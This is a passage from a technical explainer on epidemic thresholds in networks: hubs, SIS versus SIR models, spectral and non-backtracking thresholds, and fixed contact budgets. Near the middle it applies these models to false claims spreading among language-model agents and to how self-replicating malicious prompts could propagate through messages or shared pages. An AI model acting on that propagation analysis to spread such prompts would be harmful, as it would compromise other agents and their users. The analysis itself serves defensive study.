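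SIR outbreaks follow the same pattern. At γ = 3, Moreno and colleagues found that the share of nodes ever infected is also proportional to e^(−1/(mλ)) when λ is small. In their simulations at λ = 0.09, outbreaks either stayed small or reached a number of nodes proportional to the size of the network, with a wide gap between the two sizes. In the large outbreaks, almost all nodes with far more than 100 contacts caught the infection.

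Prevalence is higher when γ is below 3. With γ = 2.5 and the same average degree of 6, the equations give about 5% at λ = 0.05, roughly twenty times the figure for γ = 3. At this γ, prevalence falls only as the square of λ, so halving λ reduces prevalence to about a quarter.

### Does this solve the virus puzzle?

To test the theory, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated SIS infections on networks of up to 8.5 million nodes. They grew each network by adding nodes one at a time, each with three links that were more likely to attach to nodes that already had many links. This procedure, devised by Barabási and Albert, produces γ = 3. They then infected half the nodes and waited for the infected share to settle. The final share was proportional to e^(−C/λ), as predicted, and did not depend on the size of the network. The fitted value of C was 0.4, compared with 1/3 in the theory. They considered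 this good agreement, though at λ = 0.05 the fitted value makes the exponential factor just over a quarter of what the theory predicts.

The simulations also roughly reproduced the lifetimes of real computer viruses. When infections started from a single node with λ = 0.065, many died out almost at once. The rest disappeared at a constant rate, which was lower on larger networks. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani suggested that viruses might live longer as the Internet grew.

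This explanation does not require λ to be finely tuned. With γ = 3 and an average degree of 6, any λ below about 0.044 gives a persistent infection in fewer than one node in a thousand. If all nodes mixed equally, λ would have to lie between 0.1667 and 0.1668 to give a persistent infection that small.

It still requires every surviving virus to be weakly contagious, and the requirement gets stricter as γ falls. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani put the exponent for the Internet and the Web at about 2.5, and the exponential law does not apply at that value. On a network with that exponent and an average degree of 6, a prevalence below one in a thousand requires λ to be below about 0.006, less than a twenty-fifth of the threshold for equal mixers. Viruses may well have been that weakly contagious, but the records do not include measurements of λ.

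The slow growth of real viruses is harder to reconcile with the theory. The equation for Θ gives exponential growth at the rate β⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − μ, so very large hubs should make a new infection take off faster. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues report later simulations in which an infection quickly reached the hubs and then spread to nodes with progressively fewer contacts. In the 2001 simulations, however, infections grew more slowly, as a power of time, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani took this as support for the theory. Local exchange of software explains slow growth more directly, and a kill signal could keep prevalence low on a network without large hubs.

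Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani inferred the scale-free network from the Internet's structure rather than from the routes the viruses took. They later pointed to a study of e-mail exchanges that found a power law with an exponent close to 2. The theory shows that a very uneven network could produce persistent, rare infections, but it doesn't show that this is what happened.

### What the derivation assumes

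When contacts are constantly reshuffled, an infected node's next contact is no more likely to be infected already than any other node of the same degree, so no transmission is wasted on a neighbour it has just infected. Ferreira, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2012), in *Epidemic thresholds of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model on networks*, simulated this by redrawing every link after each infection or recovery. The thresholds they measured closely matched ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, falling towards zero as the network grew for γ = 2.25 and settling at a positive value for γ = 3.5. On fixed links the formula is only an approximation, and for SIS it can even be wrong about whether the threshold vanishes. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues also cite exact bounds, proved by Chatterjee and Durrett in 2009, that contradict the prevalence laws on fixed links.

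The derivation also assumes that links form regardless of degree, so a hub's contacts have the same mix of degrees as any other node's. Without this assumption, the chance that a link leads to an infected node depends on where the link starts, and a single Θ is no longer enough. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues give the general threshold as 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries kP(k′|k), where P(k′|k) is the chance that a link from a degree-k node leads to a degree-k′ node. According to *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks*, some early work found a positive threshold on scale-free networks with correlated degrees, where hubs may, for example, avoid one another. Later analytical arguments gave a zero threshold for γ between 2 and 3, provided that the only correlations are between pairs of linked nodes. Correlations between neighbours' degrees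 therefore seem to affect how fast the threshold approaches zero more than whether it reaches zero.

The threshold vanishes only on an infinite network, which can have hubs of unlimited degree. It is positive on any finite network, and *Evolution of networks* warns that it may be fairly large on real ones. Even a very large network may lack the hubs needed to bring the threshold close to zero. Mason and Verwoerd, in *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology*, note that researchers usually fit real data with a power law with an exponential cutoff at high degrees, and such a distribution has a finite ⟨k²⟩ however many nodes there are.

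The ⟨k²⟩ in the formula assumes that links work in both directions. *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Newman, Forrest and Balthrop, 2002) treats address books as a directed network, since a virus can use an address book to reach someone whose own address book does not list the sender. When links have directions, ⟨k²⟩ is replaced by the average, over all nodes, of the number of incoming links times the number of outgoing links. A source that thousands read adds little to this average if it reads almost nothing itself, because it will rarely catch the infection.

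Finally, the term βk means that a hub transmits at the full rate along every link at once, so a node with 10,000 contacts makes 10,000 times as many attempts per hour as a node with one, however long each attempt takes. This assumption supplies one of the two factors of k in ⟨k²⟩. It does not hold for a node that has to divide a fixed amount of time or effort among its contacts.

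## Does the threshold still vanish if a hub divides its attention?

Epidemic models can fix the exposure per link, as the derivation above does, so that an infected node's total attempts grow in proportion to its degree. They can instead give every sender the same fixed budget of attempts, which it divides among its contacts. The zero threshold depends on the first assumption. If every sender has the same budget, the threshold is positive however uneven the network is.

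### Replacing one factor of k

Fu, Small and colleagues (2008), in *Epidemic dynamics on scale-free networks with piecewise linear infectivity and immunization*, cover both conventions with one formula. Let φ(k) be the number of contacts to which an infected node of degree k could transmit at the full rate β. If it spreads its effort more thinly over more contacts, φ(k) stays the same. When contacts are constantly reshuffled, a new case has degree k with probability kp_k/⟨k⟩ and causes λφ(k) further cases early in the outbreak. Averaging over k gives R = λ⟨kφ(k)⟩/⟨k⟩, so the threshold is

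λ_c = ⟨k⟩/⟨kφ(k)⟩.

If φ(k) = k, the threshold is the familiar ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩. If φ(k) is a constant A for every node, ⟨k⟩ cancels and the threshold is 1/A. Hubs still catch the infection more often than other nodes, which accounts for one factor of k, but they no longer pass it on faster.

In the earlier network of 90 nodes with 2 contacts and 10 hubs with 22, a budget of A = 4 raises the threshold from 1/13 to 1/4, the same threshold as for equal mixers with four contacts each. At λ = 0.2, R falls from 2.6 to 0.8. Hubs still make up 55% of early cases, but each causes 0.8 new cases on average, like any other node.

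The threshold is the same whether or not recovered nodes become immune. Yang, Wang and colleagues derived a threshold of 1/A for the SIR model in *Epidemic spreading on heterogeneous networks with identical infectivity*, and their simulations agreed well with it. *Epidemic spreading and immunization with identical infectivity* reports the same threshold for the SIS model, regardless of network size.

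When each node has a fixed contact budget, hubs can even reduce the share of nodes infected. *Six Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Models on Scale-free Networks* (2015) includes a model in which an infected node contacts one random neighbour at a time. Solving its equations for the network of 90 and 10 at twice the threshold gives a steady state with about 26% of nodes infected, compared with 50% among equal mixers. About 74% of the hubs are infected at any time, which means many contacts are with hubs that are already infected.

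### Hubs with limited capacity

Many hubs probably fall between the two conventions because they can reach more contacts than an ordinary node, but not all of them at once. Olinky and Stone studied this case in *Unexpected epidemic thresholds in heterogeneous networks* (2004). According to *Epidemic spreading with nonlinear infectivity in weighted scale-free networks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2009), Olinky and Stone multiplied the transmission rate by A(k), the probability that a susceptible node acquires the infection through a link to an infected node of degree k. This is equivalent to setting φ(k) = kA(k), so the threshold depends on how quickly A(k) falls as k rises.

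Chu and colleagues let a node's infectivity grow as k^α, with α between 0 and 1. When all links have equal weight, their SIR threshold is ⟨k⟩/⟨k^(1+α)⟩, which stays positive on an infinite scale-free network if α is below γ − 2. For γ = 2.5, α must be below 1/2, so a node with 10,000 contacts would infect others less than 100 times as fast as a node with one contact.

In *Behavior of susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemics on heterogeneous networks with saturation*, Joo and Lebowitz assumed that transmission takes up both nodes' time. They defined C(k) as the effective number of contacts of a node with degree k. Limited time slows both catching and passing on the infection, so the threshold is ⟨k⟩/⟨C(k)²⟩. If C(k) levels off, the threshold is positive for every γ above 2. They suggested that stronger firewalls around well-connected computers could have a similar effect.

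A positive threshold can still be very low. With γ = 2.5 and an average degree of 6, capping C(k) at 100 gives a threshold of about 0.059, roughly a third of the 0.167 for equal mixers. A cap of 10,000 gives about 0.005. Fu and colleagues limited only φ(k), how fast a node can pass the infection on. In the same network, capping φ(k) at 100 gives a threshold of 0.038.

Gómez, Arenas and colleagues (2009), in *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks*, connected the two conventions by varying n, the number of attempts an infected node makes in each time step. Each attempt is aimed at a random neighbour, so a node with k neighbours tries any given one at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)^n. Each neighbour it tries catches the infection with probability β, and the infected node recovers with probability μ per step. If n is 1, the threshold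 is β = μ on any network. As n grows, the model approaches one in which every infected node tries all its neighbours in every step.

Applying their equations to the two example networks gives these thresholds for β/μ:

| Attempts per step | Every node has 4 contacts | 90 nodes with 2 contacts, 10 hubs with 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| All contacts | 0.25 | 0.08 |

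At first, more attempts lower the threshold in both networks because there is more contact. Beyond about four attempts, nodes with few contacts mostly retry the same neighbours, while hubs keep reaching new ones. A budget per sender therefore protects a network only if the budget is small compared with the degrees of the hubs. Gómez and colleagues also calculated infection levels for a network of 3,618 airports. With about 1,000 attempts per step, the results were much like those for contacting every neighbour.

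### Two meanings of "contact process"

Gómez and colleagues follow other physicists in using "contact process" for the model with one attempt at a time. Probabilists use the name, which goes back to Harris, for the SIS model with a fixed rate per link, as do Joo and Lebowitz.

On a regular grid, the two models differ only by a constant factor, because every node has the same number of neighbours. On a scale-free network with γ of at most 3, only one of them has a positive threshold. *Multi-state epidemic processes on complex networks* lists the contact process among the models whose threshold disappears when ⟨k²⟩ diverges, while Gómez and colleagues find a threshold of β = μ on every network. Both statements are correct because they refer to different models.

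The confusion over contact rules goes beyond this name. According to *Six Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Models on Scale-free Networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani defined one model in their papers on the vanishing threshold but analysed another.

### A fixed budget among language-model agents

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) applies the two conventions to false claims passing between language-model agents. In its model, an agent that receives a claim may reject it, or adopt it and pass it on. An agent that has adopted a claim may later correct itself. The susceptibility q is the chance that an exposure turns an agent into a new source. The invasion factor is the reproduction number R for this process.

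Suppose first that each link carries a fixed exposure τ during a case. The invasion factor is then qτΛ₁, where Λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, a table of ones and zeros showing which agents can send to which. If every agent has k contacts, Λ₁ is k, so doubling k doubles the invasion factor.

Suppose each agent has a total exposure budget b and divides it equally among its outgoing links. Niu and colleagues prove that if q is the same for all agents, the invasion factor is qb on every directed network where each agent has at least one outgoing link.

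Let M be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the share of agent j's budget that goes to agent i. Each column sums to 1 because each agent spends its whole budget. Multiplying a vector by such a matrix cannot increase the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, so no eigenvalue of M can be larger than 1 in absolute value. Multiplying a row of ones by M gives the same row, so 1 is an eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue of M is therefore 1, and that of qbM is qb.

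Early in an outbreak, an infected agent causes qb new cases on average, whether it has two contacts or 2,000. Niu and colleagues describe this result as a direct analogue of the one-attempt case in Gómez and colleagues' model. The proof would also work if agents divided their budgets unequally among their contacts, because the columns would still add up to 1.

The choice of convention matters to designers because adding links can improve accuracy. Niu and colleagues consider 32 agents that each receive an independent signal with a 65% chance of being correct. An agent needs at least 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy by taking a majority vote of its own signal and theirs. With a fixed exposure per link of τ = 0.12 and q = 2/3, the invasion factor is then at least 1.28, so a mistake can multiply in any network that reaches this accuracy. With a fixed budget, adding neighbours would not raise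 it.

The theorem doesn't determine how far a claim spreads. Niu and colleagues simulated networks of 32 agents, giving every agent in a network the same number of contacts and varying that number from 8 to 30. With a fixed budget and an invasion factor of 1.2, the share of runs in which at least seven agents came to spread the claim ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%, depending on the number of contacts.

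It also assumes that all agents are equally susceptible. If they are not, the network matters again, because a hub's susceptibility counts for more than an ordinary agent's. In the network of 90 ordinary nodes and 10 hubs, suppose that q is 0.6 for the hubs and 0.2 for the other nodes, and that b is 3. The average susceptibility of 0.24 would give an invasion factor of 0.72. But 55% of randomly followed links lead to hubs, so the actual factor is 3 × (0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.2) = 1.26. Still, the factor can never exceed b times the highest susceptibility, so unequal susceptibility cannot make the threshold vanish while the budget stays fixed.

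### Six instances of grok-4.3

Niu and colleagues also tested six agents, all instances of xAI's model grok-4.3. They connected the agents in a ring, where each had two neighbours, then added links until each had four, and then connected every agent to all five others. They wrote 36 fictional tasks, each with two possible answers. In each trial they planted a false answer in one agent and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it.

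| Neighbours per agent | Mean first-generation offspring | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 |

The planted claim spread to more agents only because more agents saw it. But the experiment fixed the exposure per link, since every neighbour received the whole claim, and it did not test senders that divided a limited amount of attention among their neighbours.

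The adoption rate of one third also came from the design. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 or 0.90, while a neighbour's false report had a stated reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the source with the higher stated reliability and answered that it was unsure when the two were equal. Two of the six private values were below 0.80, so one third of exposed agents adopted the false claim. Niu and colleagues therefore say that the experiment does not estimate how susceptible models are to false claims in general.

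On 12 of the tasks, the runs continued until the claim stopped spreading. It reached an average of 20% of the other five agents in the ring and 33% in both of the denser networks. A third was the highest possible average, because only the two agents with the weakest private sources would adopt the claim. A single run could reach two of the other five agents, or one if the claim had been planted in one of those two susceptible agents. In the ring, agents that rejected the claim could block its path to others that would have accepted it.

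All of this concerned false claims rather than malicious prompts, and an agent can adopt a false answer without following an instruction to copy it. A network of six agents is also far too small to have hubs like those in the theory.

### Separate messages and shared pages

We can only infer what this implies for self-replicating prompts. An agent that writes a separate message to each contact resembles a sender limited to a fixed number of messages. If it can send five messages before someone cleans it up, and each has a 5% chance of infecting the recipient, R is at most 0.25, whether its address book lists ten agents or 10,000.

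A document that thousands of agents read is closer to fixed exposure per link, because one edit can reach all of them, however many there are. Suppose 1,000 agents read a shared page, each has a 5% chance of being infected by a malicious text on it, and one in ten infected agents adds such a text before being cleaned up. Each infection then leads to an average of 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 5 new ones while nearly all the readers are still susceptible. With 10,000 readers, the average would be 50.

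A limit on reading could also keep the threshold positive. If every node divided a fixed amount of reading among its sources, the rows of the matrix, rather than its columns, would have equal sums, and its largest eigenvalue would again be fixed. But a shared page can accept text from any number of editors without taking in less from each, so this limit would not apply to it. The page would need another limit, such as a restriction on who can edit it or how long an edit stays up.

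The distinction depends on how an agent sends its messages as well as where. Emailing a mailing list of 10,000 agents takes about as much work as emailing one. Even having to email each agent separately offers little protection if an agent can write to everyone in its address book before anybody notices.

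## Why do SIS and SIR epidemics have different thresholds?

When contacts constantly reshuffle, the SIS and SIR models have the same threshold, ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩. On a quenched network, whose links stay fixed while the infection spreads, a hub in the SIS model can be reinfected by a contact it infected. If the degree exponent γ is above 3, this reinfection can lower the SIS threshold to zero on large networks while the SIR threshold stays positive.

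### The spectral threshold

Keeping track of fixed links takes one equation for each node instead of one for each degree. Let ρ_i be the probability that node i is infected, and let A_ij be 1 if nodes i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. In the SIS model,

dρ_i/dt = −μρ_i + β(1 − ρ_i) Σ_j A_ij ρ_j.

While infections are rare, 1 − ρ_i is close to 1, and the equation becomes linear:

dρ_i/dt = β Σ_j A_ij ρ_j − μρ_i.

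Suppose the probabilities form an eigenvector of the adjacency matrix, so that adding up the values at any node's neighbours gives Λ times the node's own value. Every probability then grows at the same rate, βΛ − μ. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, Λ₁, grows fastest, and on a connected network any initial infection includes some of it. The infection therefore grows if λ is above

λ_c = 1/Λ₁.

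This is the spectral threshold, which Castellano and Pastor-Satorras trace to Wang and colleagues in 2003. If every node has k contacts, Λ₁ equals k, so the threshold is 1/k.

The spectral threshold is only an estimate, because the equations treat the states of neighbouring nodes as independent. When links are fixed, some of an infected node's attempts to spread the infection reach neighbours that are already infected, so the real threshold is higher. *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks* (Cantwell and Moore, 2025) simulated random networks where every node has three contacts and found a threshold of about 0.545, compared with the spectral estimate of 1/3. Its own estimate came much closer to the simulated threshold by also tracking roughly how long ago each node recovered, since a recently recovered node is more likely to have infected neighbours. Nobody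 has an exact solution even for nodes arranged in a line.

To see how Λ₁ depends on hubs, we can use a standard fact about symmetric matrices. Whatever value x_i we give to each node, the ratio

Σ A_ij x_i x_j / Σ x_i²

cannot exceed Λ₁. Setting each x_i to the node's degree gives ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ if links form regardless of degree. Alternatively, we can give the largest hub the value √k_max, where k_max is its degree, give each of its neighbours the value 1, and give all other nodes 0. The ratio is then at least √k_max. So Λ₁ is at least as large as either quantity. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras cite a result by Chung, Lu and Vu that, in large random networks with power-law degrees, Λ₁ is roughly the larger of the two.

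When γ is between 2 and 3, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ grows as k_max^(3−γ), which is faster than √k_max only if γ is below 5/2. When γ is above 3, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ approaches a finite value, but √k_max keeps growing.

| Degree exponent | Λ₁ grows like | Spectral estimate for SIS | SIR threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 < γ < 5/2 | ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ | tends to 0 | tends to 0 |
| 5/2 < γ < 3 | √k_max | tends to 0 | tends to 0 |
| γ > 3 | √k_max | tends to 0 | stays positive |

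The estimate 1/√k_max can fall very slowly as the network grows. With γ = 4.5, the largest degree, k_max, typically grows as N^(1/3.5), where N is the number of nodes, so the estimate falls as N^(−1/7). The network has to be 128 times as large for the estimate to halve.

### A hub with 400 leaves

A star network, in which one hub is linked to many leaves that have no other contacts, shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the hub has 400 leaves, and let the leading eigenvector have the value h at the hub and l at each leaf. The values of a node's neighbours must add up to Λ₁ times its own value, so 400l = Λ₁h at the hub and h = Λ₁l at each leaf. Combining these gives Λ₁² = 400, so Λ₁ is 20 and the spectral threshold, 1/Λ₁, is 0.05.

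We can get the same number by following the infection from the hub to its leaves and back. At λ = 0.05, an infected hub transmits to about 400 × 0.05 = 20 leaves before it recovers. Each leaf transmits back to the hub 0.05 times on average, so together they reinfect it about once. In general, with k leaves, the infection returns to the hub λ²k times per round, which exceeds 1 when λ is above 1/√k.

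At λ = 0.1, twice the spectral threshold, the steady state that Castellano and Pastor-Satorras derived from the node equations has the hub infected about 73% of the time and about 27 of the 400 leaves infected at any moment. Simulations by Ferreira and colleagues put the real threshold of a star at about 1.5/√k_max, or 0.075 for 400 leaves. The spectral threshold scales correctly with k_max, but correlations between the hub and its leaves raise the real threshold about 50% above it. The formula for reshuffled contacts gives about 0.005, which is far too low because it assumes that a hub sometimes links to other hubs.

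Even above the threshold, an infection on a star eventually dies out by chance. In a supplement to *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* (Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2013), there is a rough calculation of how long this takes. When the hub recovers, each leaf is infected with probability p = λ/(2 + λ). The calculation uses the same p for the chance that an infected leaf then reinfects the hub before recovering. With k leaves, the chance that none of them reinfects the hub is (1 − p²)^k. A round lasts about two average case lengths, so the average lifetime is about

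2/(1 − p²)^k,

measured in case lengths. For small λ this is close to 2e^(λ²k/4), which grows exponentially with the number of leaves. At λ = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 case lengths for 400 leaves, 190 for 2,000 leaves and 17,600 for 4,000 leaves. If a case lasts a week on average, the largest of these stars would stay infected for more than 300 years. Boguñá and colleagues also simulated stars and found the same exponential trend.

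### Are a few infected hubs an epidemic?

Every network contains a star around its largest hub. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras argued that once λ exceeds 1/√k_max, this star can stay infected without being reinfected by the rest of the network. Unlike the leaves of an isolated star, the hub's neighbours have other contacts, so they pass the infection on.

To test this, they simulated SIS infections on networks with γ = 3.5, at values of λ below the mean-field threshold of 0.138. When the largest hub had fewer than 1/λ² contacts, the number of infected nodes was similar to that on a star of the same size. With larger hubs, the number of infected nodes grew in proportion to the size of the whole network, whereas on a star it grew only in proportion to the hub's degree. They concluded that infection spreading from the hub kept a share of all nodes infected.

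Goltsev, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2012) gave a different account of what happens just above 1/Λ₁ in *Localization and spreading of diseases in complex networks*. Near the threshold, each node's probability of infection is proportional to its value in the leading eigenvector. If that eigenvector is spread over the whole network, a lasting share of nodes becomes infected. If it is localized (concentrated on a hub and its neighbours), the number of infected nodes stays limited however large the network is.

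They measured localization by scaling the eigenvector so that the squares of its values add up to 1, and adding up the fourth powers. In a network of N nodes, the sum is 1/N if all nodes have the same value, and about 1/4 for a large star. In a simulated network of 100,000 nodes with γ = 4 and an average degree of 10, the largest hub had 323 contacts and the sum was 0.21, so the eigenvector was almost as concentrated as on an isolated star. Its eigenvalue was 18.47. The eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue was concentrated on another hub, with 254 contacts. The first eigenvector that was spread over the network was the third, with an eigenvalue of about 15.3.

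On this account, the infection persists around the largest hubs for λ between about 0.054 and 0.065, and a real epidemic develops gradually at higher values. Goltsev and colleagues concluded that the leading eigenvector is localized on large random networks with γ above 5/2. The spectral threshold would then mark only the value of λ at which a hub can keep itself infected.

They also examined seven real networks and found that none showed strong localization when all links counted equally, because the hubs were too small. In a map of 192,244 Internet routers, the largest hub had 1,071 contacts, while their criterion required nearly 12,000. But in a network of physicists with links weighted by how much they had collaborated, the eigenvector was concentrated on two people whose link had a weight of 34.3, compared with an average of 0.51.

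If a network's leading eigenvector is localized, an infection can exceed the network's spectral threshold and still stay mostly around one hub. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (Hoang and Nguyen, 2026) overlooks this. It proves that a community within a network cannot have a lower spectral threshold than the whole network, and infers that an outbreak in one community will inevitably cause an outbreak across the entire network. Its numerical tests use equations for the probabilities of infection, which also leave out the possibility that the infection dies out by chance.

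Lee, Shim and Noh (2012) centred their objection in *Epidemic Threshold of Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Model on Complex Networks* on chance extinction. A hub and its neighbours will eventually all be healthy at the same time, and they stay healthy if no other infected hub is near enough to reinfect them. Infection lasts longer around larger hubs, so the number of infected nodes falls extremely slowly, roughly as a power of the logarithm of time, but it still falls to zero. Physicists call this a Griffiths phase, and in a short simulation it can look like a lasting epidemic.

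They also gave an example in which the spectral threshold is clearly misleading. In it, many long chains of nodes are attached to a hub, and 1/Λ₁ tends to zero as the number of chains grows. But almost all the nodes lie far out along the chains, where each has only two contacts, and even the node equations give no lasting infection there unless λ is above 1/2.

Lee and colleagues argued that the threshold depends on whether hubs are close together. They compared two artificial networks, both with γ ≈ 3.58, grown by repeatedly replacing every link with two paths between the same nodes. In one network, the paths had lengths 1 and 5, so linked hubs stayed linked. In the other, both paths had length 3, so hubs moved further apart at every step. In simulations, the threshold appeared to be zero on the first network and about 0.65 on the second. Lee and colleagues suggested that random networks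 resemble the second unless γ is small, and so probably have a positive threshold.

### Reinfection over long distances

Boguñá and colleagues replied that hubs do not have to be neighbours to reinfect one another. An infection can travel between them through ordinary nodes, and a hub that stays infected for a very long time has many chances to pass it on.

They estimated how fast an infection travels along a single chain of d links that starts at a permanently infected node. At low λ, the infection reaches the other end at the rate

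λ(1 + 1/λ)^(−(d−1)),

where time is in average case lengths. At λ = 0.1, each extra link makes this 11 times slower. A hub five links away then catches the infection about once in 146,000 case lengths, which seems hopelessly slow. But by the formula for a star's lifetime, a hub with about 5,000 contacts would stay infected for roughly that long. The estimate is also conservative, because real networks usually have many paths between two hubs.

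In a random network, the distance between nodes grows as the logarithm of N, so the waiting time between reinfections grows as a power of N. The time an infection lasts around a hub grows exponentially with the hub's degree. If k_max grows faster than the logarithm of N, as it does with any power law, this lifetime eventually exceeds the waiting time as N grows, however small λ is. Hubs can then keep reinfecting one another, so the threshold tends to zero.

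This also explains the positive threshold that Lee and colleagues found. In the network where hubs moved apart, distances grew as about N^0.61 while the largest degree grew as about N^0.39, so the waiting time grew faster than the hubs' lifetimes.

Boguñá and colleagues tested the argument by starting outbreaks at the largest hub and counting an outbreak as endemic once it had reached half of all nodes. For γ = 3.5 and γ = 4, the threshold fell as the network grew, closely matching their calculation. The threshold was higher than the value of λ at which the largest hub and its neighbours could sustain the infection alone. Goltsev and colleagues were therefore right that an infection can persist around a hub without becoming a general epidemic, but the threshold for a general epidemic also falls towards zero on these networks.

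The argument does not imply that the threshold vanishes on every network with growing hubs. In a random network whose links form without any preference for hubs, the largest degree grows more slowly than the logarithm of N. In simulations by Boguñá and colleagues, the threshold on such networks with an average degree of 5 settled at about 1/5, whereas Castellano and Pastor-Satorras had concluded from the spectral formula that it vanishes very slowly.

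### What mathematicians have proved

The mathematicians Chatterjee and Durrett had already proved in 2009 that the SIS threshold is exactly zero for any γ on infinite random networks with power-law degrees, as Ferreira and colleagues report. A year later, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras wrote that statistical physicists had largely overlooked results of this kind. Boguñá and colleagues credit Chatterjee and Durrett with the point that hubs can reinfect one another without a direct link.

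Mountford, Valesin and Yao later proved that, for γ above 5/2 and small λ, the share of infected nodes falls as λ^(2γ−3), apart from logarithmic factors. Hubs with more than about 1/λ² contacts can stay infected, and a hub with k contacts has roughly λk infected neighbours. Summing λk over these hubs, weighted by the fraction of nodes with k contacts, gives the same power of λ. Lee and colleagues had already made this calculation, but they believed that chance would eventually end the infection around every hub.

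When γ = 3.5, the power is 4, so halving λ cuts the infected share to about a sixteenth, apart from the logarithmic factors.

Physicists continued to disagree after the proofs. In *Solving the Dynamic Correlation Problem of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Model on Networks*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2016) derived an SIS threshold of ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩), which stays positive for γ above 3 even on an infinite network. Their method includes correlations between infected neighbours but not reinfection between distant hubs. It also assumes that each link from a susceptible node has the same chance of leading to an infected node, regardless of the susceptible node's degree. The predicted infection levels matched simulations on networks of 100,000 nodes quite well, so the formula may be a good approximation at that size, but the proof rules it out for infinite networks.

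A more recent model, Ménard and Singh's cumulative merging percolation, directly describes how infected regions merge. Each long-lived hub has a reach that grows with the time it can stay infected, and two hubs merge into a cluster if each is within the other's reach. The cluster lasts longer than either hub alone, so it has a greater reach and may merge with others further away. The epidemic becomes network-wide if merging continues until one cluster spans the network. In 2020, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras used this model to analyse the SIS threshold and again found that it vanishes for every γ on large random power-law networks.

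These results apply to networks with fixed links. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras thought they were of limited interest for human disease, because people's contacts change quickly and the mean-field formula may then be more accurate. But *Susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics on the rewired configuration model* (2017) predicts that the threshold still vanishes as the largest degree grows, as long as links change at a finite rate. Presumably some of a hub's contacts stay linked to it long enough to reinfect it.

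### A hub that can be infected only once

In the SIR model, a star cannot stay infected. At λ = 0.1, a hub with 400 leaves infects about 36 of them before it recovers. Those leaves cannot infect it again, so the outbreak ends when they recover. In a larger network they could infect their other contacts, but the hub would still be infectious only once.

A hub's contribution to an SIR outbreak therefore grows only as k², as in the mean-field calculation. If γ is above 3, this growth is too slow to outweigh the rarity of large hubs, so the threshold stays positive. In the SIS model, a hub's contribution also depends on how long it and its neighbours keep reinfecting one another. That time grows exponentially with k, fast enough to outweigh the rarity of large hubs under any power law.

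In 2010, Prakash and colleagues claimed that the spectral threshold holds for all epidemic processes. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras tested this by simulating SIR outbreaks on fixed networks of three sizes, with γ = 4.5. The spectral estimate fell from 0.112 to 0.080 to 0.057 as the networks grew, while the mean-field estimate stayed at about 0.31. The mean-field estimate was much more accurate, and the simulated threshold did not fall towards zero.

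The adjacency matrix gives the wrong answer for SIR because it allows an infection to go from a hub to a leaf and straight back. The non-backtracking matrix gives a better estimate because it excludes these immediate returns. Its rows and columns represent directed links, so each ordinary link appears once in each direction. The entry for a pair of directed links is 1 if the infection can travel along one and then the other without immediately returning, so after going from i to j, it can continue to any neighbour of j except i.

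Early in an SIR outbreak, an infection that has travelled from i to j continues along each of these next links with probability T. Multiplying the expected number of transmissions along every directed link by T times the matrix gives the expected numbers in the next generation. If Λ_B is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the numbers grow when TΛ_B exceeds 1, so the estimated threshold is

T_c = 1/Λ_B.

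If every node has four contacts, the infection can continue along three links at each step. Λ_B is then 3 and T_c is 1/3, the same as the percolation result. On large random networks with uneven degrees, Λ_B is about (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩, which again gives the percolation formula. The two matrices differ most on a star. The adjacency matrix of the star with 400 leaves has a largest eigenvalue of 20, but every eigenvalue of its non-backtracking matrix is 0, because an infection that starts at a leaf can spread through the hub to the other leaves but no further.

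The non-backtracking estimate uses the actual links rather than only the degrees, so it accounts for whether hubs link to one another. Like the percolation formula, it ignores short loops, so it can be too low where such loops are common. Cantwell and Moore also use the non-backtracking matrix in a standard approximation that treats linked pairs of nodes together. They note that the corresponding approximation for percolation is asymptotically exact on networks with few short loops, but the SIS version is still noticeably inaccurate on the same networks.

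One-way links can have a similar effect in the SIS model, since the contacts a hub infects may have no link back to it. *Epidemic threshold and localization of the SIS model on directed complex networks* (2025) finds that, under the quenched mean-field approximation, the SIS threshold on directed networks does not depend on the degree distribution.

### Can a cleaned node catch it again?

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras conjectured that their result extends beyond these two models. They expected the threshold to vanish on infinite fixed networks for any epidemic that can settle into a steady state, and to follow mean-field theory for all other epidemics.

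Temporary immunity is an exception. Ferreira, Sander and Pastor-Satorras reported in 2016 that if nodes are immune for a while after recovering, the threshold stays positive for large γ, even though the infection can persist. This is because the infected leaves of a star recover while its hub is immune, and there may be none left to reinfect the hub when it becomes susceptible again.

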